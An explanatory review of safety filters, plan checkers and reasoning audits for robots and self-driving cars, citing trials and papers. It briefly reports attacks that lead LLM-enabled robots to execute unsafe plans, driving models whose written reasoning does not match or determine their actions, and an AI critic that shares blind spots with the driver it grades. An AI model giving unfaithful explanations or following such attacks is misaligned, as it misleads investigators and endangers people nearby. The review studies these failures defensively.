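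Waymo also uses an AI "critic" to grade the driving, because it says the driver would otherwise risk grading itself. But according to Waymo's December 2025 account, the driver, the simulator and the critic all derive from one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could affect the driving, the test and the grade together. Results from real roads avoid this problem, but Waymo's crash record covers its whole service and can't show how much the validation layer contributes. Measuring that would require Waymo to publish results from the same scenarios with the layer switched off.

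## Robot trials: what checking each action costs

A machine can do damage while carrying out an order. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They proposed giving planners explicit constraints against such side effects. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids the agent from ever making a given condition false, such as "this file is on disk or on backup tape", and it overrides human orders. A weaker "restore" constraint requires the agent to tidy up before it finishes, for example by recompressing files it had to open, but the order takes priority if the two conflict.

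The planner checks the effects of each action it considers against every constraint. If a harmful effect already held at the start, the action does no new harm and can go ahead. If the harm occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner can make sure they don't arise. It can also add a step that prevents the harm, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it rejects the action and looks for another.

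Suppose three plans would free enough disk space: delete a paper, back it up to tape and then delete it, or compress some old logs. The constraint removes the first plan and leaves two. If the tape drive is broken and there are no logs, no plan remains, and the agent should refuse the order. Removing options can speed up planning because the planner has fewer to examine. But if the constraint removes the short plans, the planner may have to search much deeper, or may never stop searching.

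Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything about its surroundings, that only its own actions change them, and that every action has a predictable effect. None of this is true of a robot arm working beside a person, so current filters check the robot's movements as it makes them.

### Staying on the learned path

Many robot arms now run on diffusion policies, networks that learn a task from recorded human demonstrations and generate a short sequence of movements at a time. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) explain why ordinary safety filters work badly with these policies. A barrier-function filter, described earlier, may push the arm sideways to keep it away from a moving hand. The demonstrators had no such filter, so the arm ends up in positions that are missing from the training data. The policy's next movements are then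 unreliable, and the arm may not return to the task.

Their own filter changes only the arm's speed. It turns the policy's next few movements into a smooth path, then repeatedly works out everywhere the arm and the person could reach. The arm carries on if it could still stop on its path in time; otherwise, it performs the last stop that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm looks much like one in the demonstrations.

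In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded in 70 percent of runs with the filter off and 69 to 72 percent with it on. With a barrier-function filter instead, it succeeded in 4 percent. With no filter and a different controller, which moves the gripper directly instead of converting its path into joint angles, the same policy succeeded in 91 percent. The conversion therefore seems to have lowered the success rate by about 21 points, far more than the first filter did.

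Römer and colleagues then tested a real arm, with 30 runs for each result:

| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in an unsafe state without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with a vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a printed face's mouth | 63% | 63% | 85% |

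A three-point difference here is a single run, so the filter had no measurable effect on success. It did reduce the time in an unsafe state to zero in every task. An unsafe state is one in which a forbidden collision was possible, whether or not one happened. On the sorting task, the success rate with the barrier-function filter was only 43 percent, and successful runs took slightly longer, at 35.8 seconds compared with 32.6.

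Braking along the path works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move away. But a box left on the path would stop the arm permanently. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around fixed obstacles to future work.

### Speed and separation near people

In these trials, Römer and colleagues apply two kinds of safety limit from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work near people. *Speed and separation monitoring* forbids contact, so the robot must be stationary whenever a collision could occur. *Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch a person as long as the impact stays below thresholds for pain and injury.

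With speed and separation monitoring, a slower robot can work closer to people. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs half a second to stop and travels 0.3 metres in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 metres in the same half second, so the arm must start reacting while they are at least 1.1 metres apart. If the arm moves at half the speed, 0.58 metres is enough.

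Power and force limits can require a robot to move very slowly. Römer and colleagues allowed impacts of up to 0.265 joules on a hand that is free to move, 0.014 joules on a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules near the eye. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimetres per second.

Their sorting trial gives a rough idea of the time lost. Successful runs took about 50 percent longer with a person at the table (32.6 seconds) than without one (21.7 seconds). But in the runs without a person, the blocks always started in the same places and nobody removed any, which probably explains part of the gap. In those runs, the smooth path that the filter needs cut the task from 25.2 seconds to 21.7. The time lost in a factory would depend mainly on how often people come near the robot, which a tabletop trial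 can't measure.

### Several ways out

A filter with a single escape manoeuvre fails when that manoeuvre stops being safe. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a library of fallback manoeuvres, such as stopping, reversing or turning in different directions. At each step the filter simulates all of them a few seconds ahead and discards those that would lead to a collision. From the rest it picks the fallback that leaves the widest range of safe commands, then applies the command in that range closest to the one the planner chose.

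In one simulation, a delivery robot shares a hospital corridor with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers. The stretchers fill the corridor and travel at 3.0 m/s, slightly faster than the robot's top speed of 2.85 m/s. The robot can't stop in the corridor, pass the stretchers or outrun them, so it has to enter a side room and wait. It reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases with the library filter, and in at most 14 with any filter whose only fallback was to retrace the robot's route.

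Kim and colleagues also tested a version with the same library that always chose the fallback requiring the smallest immediate change to the planner's command. These are the failure rates in four simulations of 100 trials each:

| Simulation | Library filter | Same library, smallest change | Best filter with one fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| Highway with black ice | 0% | 34% | 14% |
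| Drone in a warehouse | 0% | 82% | 68% |
| Drone among 48 moving obstacles | 0% | 16% | 1% |

In the corridor, the smallest change usually meant driving on towards the stretchers until it was too late to reach a room. Always choosing the smallest intervention can leave the robot with no other options, although designers usually want interventions to be small. The last row shows that a single good fallback is sometimes nearly enough.

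A poor fallback can also greatly limit a car's speed. In a separate set of tests on the icy road, filters that could only brake passed at no more than 2.75 m/s. The library filter passed at 10 m/s, the highest speed tested, because it could change lanes. These figures probably overstate the benefit for a complete car, since Kim and colleagues deliberately used a highway planner that ignored obstacles.

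Kim and colleagues' hardware tests mainly show that the method runs fast enough. A small rover drove between waypoints for three minutes while three people walked around a 4 by 3 metre area. A quadrotor flew twice, once among 10 virtual obstacles and once among 12, and reached 11 waypoints each time. Its onboard computer needed about 32 milliseconds per check, which fits within the 50 milliseconds between commands. A motion-capture system tracked the rover and the people, and the software supplied the virtual obstacles' exact positions, so neither test included the perception errors described earlier. They did not run competing filters on the hardware.

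### A learned filter that adjusts itself

For robots that work from camera images, engineers often train a network to estimate how safe each action is. A simple filter switches the robot to a backup policy when the estimate falls below a threshold, which stays the same however unfamiliar the situation is.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold during operation. After each step, their filter compares the predicted safety value with the one it computes from the next image. It then updates a permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$:

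$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ sets how fast the filter adapts, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome was worse than the filter's lower bound and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. Four correct predictions therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five. When the permitted rate is lower, the filter uses a larger safety margin.

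The guarantee is soft because, like that of ordinary conformal prediction, it holds only on average, so the misses may all occur when they are most dangerous. It also applies to the network's own estimate of safety, which may be wrong about the real surroundings. The backup is only the safest policy the network has learned, so switching to it may not prevent a crash.

In a simple steering simulation, the car took fewer unsafe steps with the adaptive filter than with a fixed threshold. The average per run fell from 1.2 to zero with familiar dynamics, and from 4.8 to 1.7 with random steering disturbances. The car reached every goal with either filter.

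A harder simulation, in which a car had to find goals among fixed and movable obstacles, shows a large cost:

| Filter | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 44 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 20 | 0.8 |

Huriot and colleagues describe the tradeoff as positive, which is fair compared with a fixed threshold. But whichever filter it used, the car reached about a fifth as many goals as it did without one, or fewer. The backup was in control more than 40 percent of the time, and it was trained to avoid obstacles, not to reach goals.

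### Plans from language models

Some household robots use a language or vision-language model to turn an instruction into a list of steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines such a plan as a finite sequence of actions from a fixed set of tools. It also defines a safe success rate, the share of tasks that the robot completes correctly without breaking a safety rule, so a robot that refuses every task scores zero.

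The simplest limit is to shorten the list of actions a robot can take. A robot without a "pour" action can't pour water over a laptop, but it can't fill a glass either. No such list can handle the example in *RoboSafe* (2025), where "turn on the microwave" is safe if there is food inside but dangerous if there is a fork.

Rules about the situation can separate these cases if someone has written the right ones. *RoboSafe* compares several checkers on three robot planners in a simulated home, all built on GPT-4o, a model that is now old. AgentSpec applies rules that people wrote in advance. ThinkSafe has a model judge each action before the robot performs it. RoboSafe's own checker has a vision-language model write short tests for the current scene, which ordinary software then runs. It also keeps track of unfinished duties, such as turning off the stove within two steps, and inserts the missing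 action if the robot forgets. The averages for the three planners were:

| Checker | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| AgentSpec (written rules) | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| ThinkSafe (model judges each action) | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 32% |

The written rules only slightly reduced how many safe tasks the robots completed, but they missed most of the hazards. ThinkSafe stopped nearly all the hazards but also prevented about three-quarters of the safe tasks that the robots could otherwise complete. RoboSafe's checker stopped about as many hazards as ThinkSafe while interfering with safe tasks only slightly more than the written rules did. By adding missing steps, it quadrupled the share of long tasks that robots completed safely. Its starting knowledge came from examples in the same benchmark,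 which helped its results. On a real robot arm, the checker prevented the robot from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure lying below, but two demonstrations are too few to establish an error rate.

According to *HomeGuard* (2026), written rules do badly in real homes because descriptions of cluttered rooms are unreliable and objects can interact in more ways than anyone can list. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), a protected language model turns each general rule into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings, such as which places it must avoid and in what order it must act. Software then changes any plan that violates them. Under attacks designed to make the robot misbehave, this reduced the share of unsafe plans it executed from over 92 percent to below 3 percent, with no loss of performance on safe plans. Written rules can therefore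 work well if they are reliably adapted to the robot's surroundings.

Checking one step at a time misses dangers that arise from a combination of steps. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give the example of a robot that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks harmless in the original scene. Their checker, a small vision-language model, reads the whole plan before the robot moves. It classified 87 percent of 1,992 test plans correctly, compared with 61 percent for an existing checker that judged each step separately. The published scores imply that the new checker caught about 87 percent of the unsafe plans and wrongly rejected about 13 percent of the safe ones.

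It did much worse on 100 plans in which the danger, if any, came only from the combination of steps. The scores imply these counts:

| How the same checker read the plan | Unsafe plans caught, of 50 | Safe plans wrongly rejected, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 30 | 24 |
| Whole plan | 44 | 27 |

The checker caught many more hazards when it read the whole plan, but it still rejected over half of the safe plans. Chen and colleagues used generated images and ran no robot, so their results don't show how many tasks a robot would finish with the checker.

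A formal checker avoids such guesswork when engineers can specify the task exactly, but the planner still has to produce a plan that passes. *SafeInferCom* (2026) reports that a language model may repeat the same mistake after feedback, such as trying to move a block before clearing the one on top of it. Plans that pass may also contain unnecessary actions. A weak checker can make plans worse. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), one method of revising plans with a small language model led to more unnecessary actions and more steps in the wrong order. Adding formal logic gave much better results.

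### When a filter helps

Most of these trials added a filter to a trained policy. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, kept filters on while policies learned, which the theorem by Oh and colleagues supports. A conventional Simplex filter lowered the average return from 479 to 385 on a simulated pole-balancing task. On a simulated four-legged robot, it nearly eliminated safety violations and raised the return from 602 to 1,881, presumably because the robot spent less of its training on failures.

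A plausible explanation for the pole-balancing loss is that the policy learns little from a Simplex filter's interventions about how to avoid the next one. When the filter overrules the policy, the executed action no longer depends on what the policy proposed. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues set the policy's target position 10 or 20 centimetres from the point to which the backup steered the cart. The filter kept intervening and learning stalled.

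Their alternative blends the two commands, with the backup's share $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{backup}}$$

If the policy outputs a push of 8 newtons, the backup outputs −4 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the blended push is 5 newtons. The blend restored the pole-balancing return to 478 without any violations. On a simulated quadrotor it scored 741, compared with 18 for the Simplex filter. On the four-legged robot its average was slightly higher than the Simplex filter's, but results varied too much between runs to show which was better. In three runs on a physical cart and pole, the policy relied less on the backup as it learned.

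How much a filter reduces a robot's capability seems to depend mostly on what the robot can do after an intervention. Capability falls sharply when the backup controller moves the robot away from its goal, when an intervention leaves the robot in a situation its policy never learned to handle, or when the checker doesn't distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones. It falls only slightly when the filter just delays a movement that the policy can then resume, as on the sorting table. Results improve when the filter prevents failures that would have ended the task, or supplies a step or an escape route that the planner lacked.

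## Model tests: does readable reasoning steer the plan?

A safety filter can block a path without anyone learning why the planner proposed it. Some engineers therefore also limit how the planner reaches its decision, by requiring the model to write out its reasons or list the facts it has detected before it outputs a path. People can read this text, and software can check it against the scene. But the car has to generate the text while it is moving, and the text explains little if the model chooses its path for other reasons.

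### Reasoning in words

Most of the models are vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and text and output movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short explanation, then generates a path for about the next six seconds. Each step can draw on everything before it, so the explanation could influence the path.

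NVIDIA's engineers wrote new training explanations because they found the existing ones poor. Many of those contained advice to be cautious but no driving decision. Others included events that happened after the decision, because the labeller had watched the whole clip. The new explanations link each decision to something visible at the time.

The reasoning model planned up to 12 percent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters.

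The obvious drawback of reasoning in words is the time it takes. Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that a car's control loop has to finish within about 20 to 100 milliseconds, while one pass through a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000. At 36 km/h, a car travels 5 to 20 metres during one pass, and 20 metres is the whole distance to the stopped car in the earlier example. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds in road tests, or about one metre of travel, so a system can reason in words and still meet the 100-millisecond limit, though only just.

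### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning replaces words with vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network that people can't read directly. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) argue that language is badly suited to geometry and to interactions between several road users. They also note that a model may write "go left" and then turn right.

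The LCDrive model alternates between proposing actions and predicting outcomes. It first compresses the last second of movement of the 64 nearest road users into two vectors. It then proposes one second of driving, in ten steps, and predicts two more vectors that represent the other road users during that second. It uses this prediction to propose the next second, and continues until the plan covers five seconds. It does this twice to produce two possible futures, and uses both to generate its final path.

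Tan and colleagues trained the prediction step on recorded drives. They took the other road users' later positions and recalculated them relative to where the proposed driving would have put the car. The recorded road users can't respond to the proposal, so LCDrive doesn't learn how traffic would have reacted to it. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded paths close to the human driver's.

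The data came from a collection of more than 1,700 hours of real driving. Tan and colleagues used 39,072 clips for training and 23,758 for testing, about 87 and 53 hours. General driving made up 30 percent of the clips, and 14 specific situations, such as merging and turning, made up 5 percent each. These were the main results:

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Left the road within 5 seconds | Collided within 5 seconds |
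|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1.76 m | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Text reasoning | 1.65 m | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Latent, before reinforcement learning | 1.67 m | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Latent, after reinforcement learning (LCDrive) | 1.63 m | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Both kinds of reasoning clearly worked better than none, but they were nearly tied with each other. Each did better on three of the six measures Tan and colleagues used. They write that LCDrive had a lower average error than the text model in every type of situation, but in their own figures the text model had the lower error in 9 of 15. Averaged over the 14 specific situations, both models were 1.78 metres from the human path, so LCDrive's overall lead comes from general driving. The comparison is also uneven, because the text model had trained on over 100 times as much driving data and only LCDrive had the final round of reinforcement learning.

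The evidence that LCDrive is faster is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Tan and colleagues counted tokens, the small units a model generates in sequence, and did not report times. LCDrive used about 120 tokens of reasoning in the main test, while the text model used 72 on average. Smaller versions of LCDrive with 24 to 60 tokens still beat a model without reasoning, but in that test they received the true positions of other road users. LCDrive's fixed reasoning length is an advantage because a car has to allow time for the longest explanation, and the longest text explanation was 252 tokens.

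*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, cites a comparison that did measure time. A model called OneVL took 4.46 seconds with latent reasoning and 6.58 seconds with text, and its driving scores were almost the same. Latent reasoning was therefore about a third faster by time taken, but both times are far too long for a moving car.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to translate LCDrive's latent vectors into something a person can interpret. An engineer can plot the proposed actions on a map, because they use the same code as the final path. But the predictions about other road users, which would explain why the model preferred one proposal to another, are unreadable. To illustrate their paper, Tan and colleagues had to use a version that received the true positions.

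Guidance on what latent vectors should represent also improves planning. In *LaST-VLA*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a planner's latent vectors to match the internal features of two large models, one that captures 3D geometry and one that predicts video. The planner scored 91.3 out of 100 on NAVSIM with this supervision. Without it, the score fell to 89.8 and fluctuated late in training, though the planner still beat versions with text reasoning (87.2) and no reasoning (86.0).

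### Readable and faithful

These comparisons measure how well a model drives when it reasons, not whether the reasoning determines the path. Suppose a car stops at a junction and its reasoning reads "red light, stopping". If the model stopped only because the car in front did, the explanation is readable and matches the action but isn't faithful, and the model may run a red light when there is no car in front.

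For this reason, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) treats agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It looks for failures at every stage, from what the model reports seeing to what it does. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and actions 37 percent more consistent. By the paper's standard, this doesn't show that the reasoning steers the plan, because a model can also become more consistent by learning to describe a path it would have chosen anyway.

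Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested more directly whether the plan depends on the written reasoning. They built about 50,000 training examples from real driving in the nuPlan data, then trained versions of several vision-language models with different parts of the examples removed. Planning scores barely changed without the written reasoning but fell sharply without the vehicle's speed, past positions and navigation goal. A version given only that vehicle and route information, with no images or reasoning, planned as well as the full model or better. Extra reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to encourage reasoning, didn't make the plan depend on it.

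This is strong evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary for a good score, but weaker evidence that a model trained to reason ignores what it writes, since the version without reasoning may have learned another way to plan. The training text may also partly explain this result. GPT-4.1 wrote it after seeing the path the human driver went on to take, so the models learned from explanations of a path that was already known.

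Tang and colleagues describe a better test, in which the tester edits the reasoning and checks whether the path changes. Changing "the pedestrian is waiting" to "the pedestrian is crossing" should make the car yield, while rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should have no effect. The edited text has to describe a plausible scene, or the model may react to the oddity. The tester should also look for a change of manoeuvre instead of an exact shift in the path, because software that runs after the model may adjust the details. A model that passes can still be dangerous, because a model that relies on its stated reasoning will also act on false statements in it.

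Small image changes may also alter a model's path while its explanation stays the same, according to earlier work cited in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026).

### A fact sheet that can overrule the planner

Jain and colleagues took the reasoning out of the planner. They froze an existing end-to-end planner, Drive-JEPA, so nothing they added could change its internals. For each scene, Drive-JEPA proposes 32 paths covering the next four seconds, scores them and follows the one with the best score.

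A separate vision-language model uses images from three front cameras to fill in a fact sheet. The sheet lists the free width on each side of the route, the neighbouring lanes and which of them are oncoming, the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the position and speed of other road users, and the free distance before the car must stop. Every entry describes the present, so engineers can compare it with a map and labelled objects.

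Ordinary software then checks each path against five clauses:

- No corner of the car goes more than 0.5 metres beyond the stated free width.
- The car stays at least 0.5 metres from every listed road user, assuming each keeps its stated velocity.
- The car never drives in an oncoming lane.
- The car stops before the line at a red light.
- The front bumper goes no more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

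Suppose the sheet gives a free distance of 20 metres and the planner's top-ranked path runs for 30. The check removes that path. If the second-ranked path runs for 22 metres and satisfies the other clauses, the car follows it. The log shows which clause removed the first path and which fact it relied on, and a reviewer can measure the distance. If all 32 paths fail, the car follows the planner's original choice, so the check can't guarantee safety the way a filter with a verified backup can.

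After training, the model always produced a usable sheet, but the sheets contained serious errors. On 800 real scenes, the free distance listed on the sheet was within 2 metres of the true distance 72 percent of the time. In a fifth of the scenes where the car had to stop, the sheet listed the road as clear. The model also missed about a third of red lights.

### Shuffled facts and the matched control

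The check could raise the driving score even if the facts made no difference, because the planner's top-ranked path might be a poor one in just those scenes where the check steps in, so that any other path would do better. Jain and colleagues ran two controls to test this possibility. In one, the check used a fact sheet from a different scene. In the other, the matched control, the software changed the planner's choice in the same frames as the real check but moved to the next-best path without consulting any facts.

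They tested the check on navhard, a difficult part of NAVSIM that also scores situations the planner's own driving could lead to. The frozen planner scored 41.2 out of 100. The table gives the gains with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Facts used by the check | Score | Gain over no check | Gain over shuffled facts | Gain over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's fact sheet | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
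| Exact facts from maps and labels | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The gain over shuffled facts is the largest in the first row, but part of it only reflects the harm that wrong facts do. The planner's implied score with shuffled facts is about 40.1, which is lower than its score alone. The matched control is the fairer comparison, and the interval for that gain just includes zero. The model's facts probably helped, but 225 groups of scenes weren't enough to establish it.

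The 3.6-point margin with exact facts is clear, so a check of this kind can improve driving if its facts are right. However, more accurate facts didn't reliably produce better driving. Jain and colleagues retrained the model on its most common mistakes, which made its facts about traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

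They also gave the same facts to two learned components as ordinary inputs. The first, which re-ranked the planner's paths, clearly used the facts, because removing them changed its choice in more than a third of frames. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without, and its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. The second, a retrained version of the planner's final stage, scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without. Neither difference was statistically clear, and nobody could have told which fact had changed a given choice in either component. Both components drove worse than the original planner, so a better design might still make use of the facts.

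### The same facts in a stronger system

A check can look useful only because the planner it corrects is weak. Jain and colleagues therefore built a better system around the frozen planner by adding a network that scores more candidate paths and another that keeps each plan consistent with the previous one. Neither network uses the fact sheet, and together they raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8.

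In this fuller system, the facts were used only to limit how far the car could travel to the stated free distance plus 3 metres. The limit raised the score by 0.3 points on navhard, well within the noise, and lowered it by 2.0 points on navtest, a set of 12,146 more ordinary scenes. Most of that drop came from lost progress and comfort, since the car slows down unnecessarily when the stated distance is too short.

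The limit gained 3.7 points on the 344 navtest scenes where the frozen planner made a serious mistake, such as a collision or leaving the road, but lost 2.1 on the rest. In the difficult scenes, distances taken from other scenes worked about as well as the model's own, so the benefit may have come from stopping sooner, whatever the stated reason. The limit was not especially helpful in rare types of scene, where the model was less reliable. Its free distance was accurate in about half of the rare groups on navhard, compared with nine in ten of the common ones.

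### Learning from a rule-based planner's record

Song and colleagues' models learned from explanations that another model wrote afterwards. A rule-based planner is a better source because it is a program whose decision steps engineers can record as it runs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three such planners in simulation, including PDM-Closed, and saved their internal steps and chosen paths. For each type of scene, the researchers used the record and path from the planner that drove it best.

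They rewrote each record under four headings. For a stopped car in the lane, the entries might run as follows:

- **Scene:** the car is following its route at 10 m/s.
- **Constraint:** a stationary car is 20 metres ahead.
- **Candidates:** holding speed leads to a collision, moving left meets oncoming traffic, and braking is safe.
- **Decision:** brake and stop behind the car.

A vision-language model then learned from 77,558 examples, drawn from 520 scenarios, to write this record from camera images and produce the matching path. With three cameras, the average distance from the target path over three seconds was 0.47 metres without reasoning, 0.28 with a short record and 0.26 with a detailed one. The share of paths that missed the target by more than a set amount fell from 8.3 percent without reasoning to 6.9 percent with the short record and 6.4 percent with the detailed one. The short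 record produced most of the improvement, which is useful because detailed reasoning takes longer to generate.

The target path came from the rule-based planner, so these figures measure how well the model imitates that planner. Gao and colleagues ran no closed-loop test to measure how well the trained model drives.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* describes the reasoning as faithful by construction. That is true of the original planner, whose recorded steps produced its path, but not necessarily of the model that learned from it. The model could learn to write a convincing record and draw a good path from the same images, with little connection between the two. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the record helps, but it could have helped by teaching the model during training what to notice. Editing the record and checking whether the path changes, as Tang and colleagues propose, would help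 settle this, but none of the main comparisons in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* does so.

### The price of a reason and the value of an audit

Readable reasoning doesn't seem to make driving worse than no reasoning. In the tests of *Alpamayo-R1*, LCDrive and *LaST-VLA*, models that reasoned in words did better than models that didn't reason. They were less accurate only than models that used latent reasoning, by a margin that ranged from almost nothing in LCDrive's tests to about 4 points out of 100 in *LaST-VLA*. Computing time is a larger and more certain drawback of readable reasoning.

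Engineers can make these systems faster by using language less often. Guo and Su describe a system that calls its language model in only about 15 percent of scenarios, runs 1.9 times as fast as one that always calls it, and matches its accuracy. They also describe a small vision-only model that learned from a language model 70 times its size, drove better than that model on one benchmark, and uses no language while driving. But the first system gives no reason for most of its decisions, and the second never gives one. If language is useful mainly for training, companies that care about speed will have little reason to keep a language model in the car.

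A fluent written explanation, whether or not it helps a driver or passenger, is a weak basis for auditing a decision afterwards, because the investigator can't tell whether the model used it. Jain and colleagues' fact check does better because each fact is specific enough to compare with the scene, and fixed software applies it to the path, so the investigator can see in the log exactly what the fact changed.

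Such a log can still contain wrong reasons. The check changed the planner's choice in 1,221 navhard frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated problem in only 40 percent of them. An investigator could find those errors one by one, which latent reasoning does not allow, but only after the car had acted on them.

The log is also uninformative when the check doesn't intervene, as happened in about four-fifths of frames. A pedestrian missing from the fact sheet triggers no clause and leaves no entry. The log doesn't show why the planner chose one permitted path over another either, because that choice still happens inside the frozen network.

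## Experiments with people: legible motion and explanations

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor has a second or two to work out what it will do, usually from its movement alone, whereas an investigator can spend days studying a log of rejected paths. Roboticists have tried to help by making planners choose motion that people can easily interpret. In cars with a person at the wheel, they have also tried showing the reasons for the planner's choice on a screen.

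### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew the distinction between legible and predictable motion that later work relies on. Legible motion helps an observer infer the robot's goal, whereas predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows the target expects the arm to move in a straight line, but that path tells an observer who doesn't know it little, because for most of the way the arm points at both cups. If the arm swings out to the right first, the uninformed observer can rule out the left cup early, but the path is longer and the informed observer may wonder what the arm is doing. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can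 conflict.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the usual model of the observer:

$$P(g^* \mid \text{path}) = \frac{e^{-C(g^*)/\lambda}}{\sum_{g} e^{-C(g)/\lambda}}$$

The left side is the observer's belief in the true goal $g^*$ after seeing part of the path. $C(g)$ is the cost of that motion if the robot were heading for goal $g$, so it is low when the motion is an efficient way to reach $g$. Belief in a goal falls exponentially with this cost. The number $\lambda$ stands for inattention.

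Suppose the straight path has a cost of 1.0 for the right cup and 1.5 for the left, and inattention is 0.5. The two terms are $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-3} = 0.050$, so belief in the right cup is 0.135 / 0.185, or 0.73. An exaggerated path might have a cost of 1.2 for the right cup and 2.4 for the left, which raises the belief to 0.92. This path is less predictable because its cost for the true goal is higher, but it is more legible because the gap between the two costs has grown from 0.5 to 1.2.

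For a distracted observer (inattention 2), the exaggerated path produces a belief of only 0.65, and the straight path 0.56. Raising this observer's belief to 0.92 would require a cost gap of 4.8, four times that of the exaggerated path.

Exaggerated motion makes a robot's goal clearer to people only up to a point, although by this formula more exaggeration is always better. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path and tested the results on novice users. Legibility rose within the limit, but beyond it the motion confused users and they grew less confident about the robot's goal. Presumably someone who sees a very strange path starts to doubt that the robot is heading for either cup. The formula leaves out that possibility because it includes only two goals.

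A designer can also use this mathematics to hide a robot's goal. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) describe a method for adjusting a robot's motion from very clear to deliberately ambiguous. They have tried it only in simulation, without human observers.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know what a moving robot should make clear to someone who is also moving. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory. Each of 45 people walked back and forth along it, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way at 0.33 m/s. Everyone met five versions of the robot's controller:

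- **Destination:** the robot favoured motion that showed which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** it showed whether it would pass on the left or the right, a choice the software had made at random beforehand.
- **Adaptive side:** it showed a passing side too, but picked the one the person seemed less likely to take, and could change its choice on the way.
- **Social Momentum:** an older method that strengthens whichever passing side is already emerging from the two movements.
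- **No signal:** the robot made progress and avoided collisions, nothing more.

The "passing settled" column below shows how long before their closest approach the robot and person were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart and stayed on course from then on.

| Version | Passing settled | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s before | 23% | 5.75 |
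| Adaptive side | 1.16 s before | 19% | 5.66 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s before | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 s before | 14% | 5.05 |
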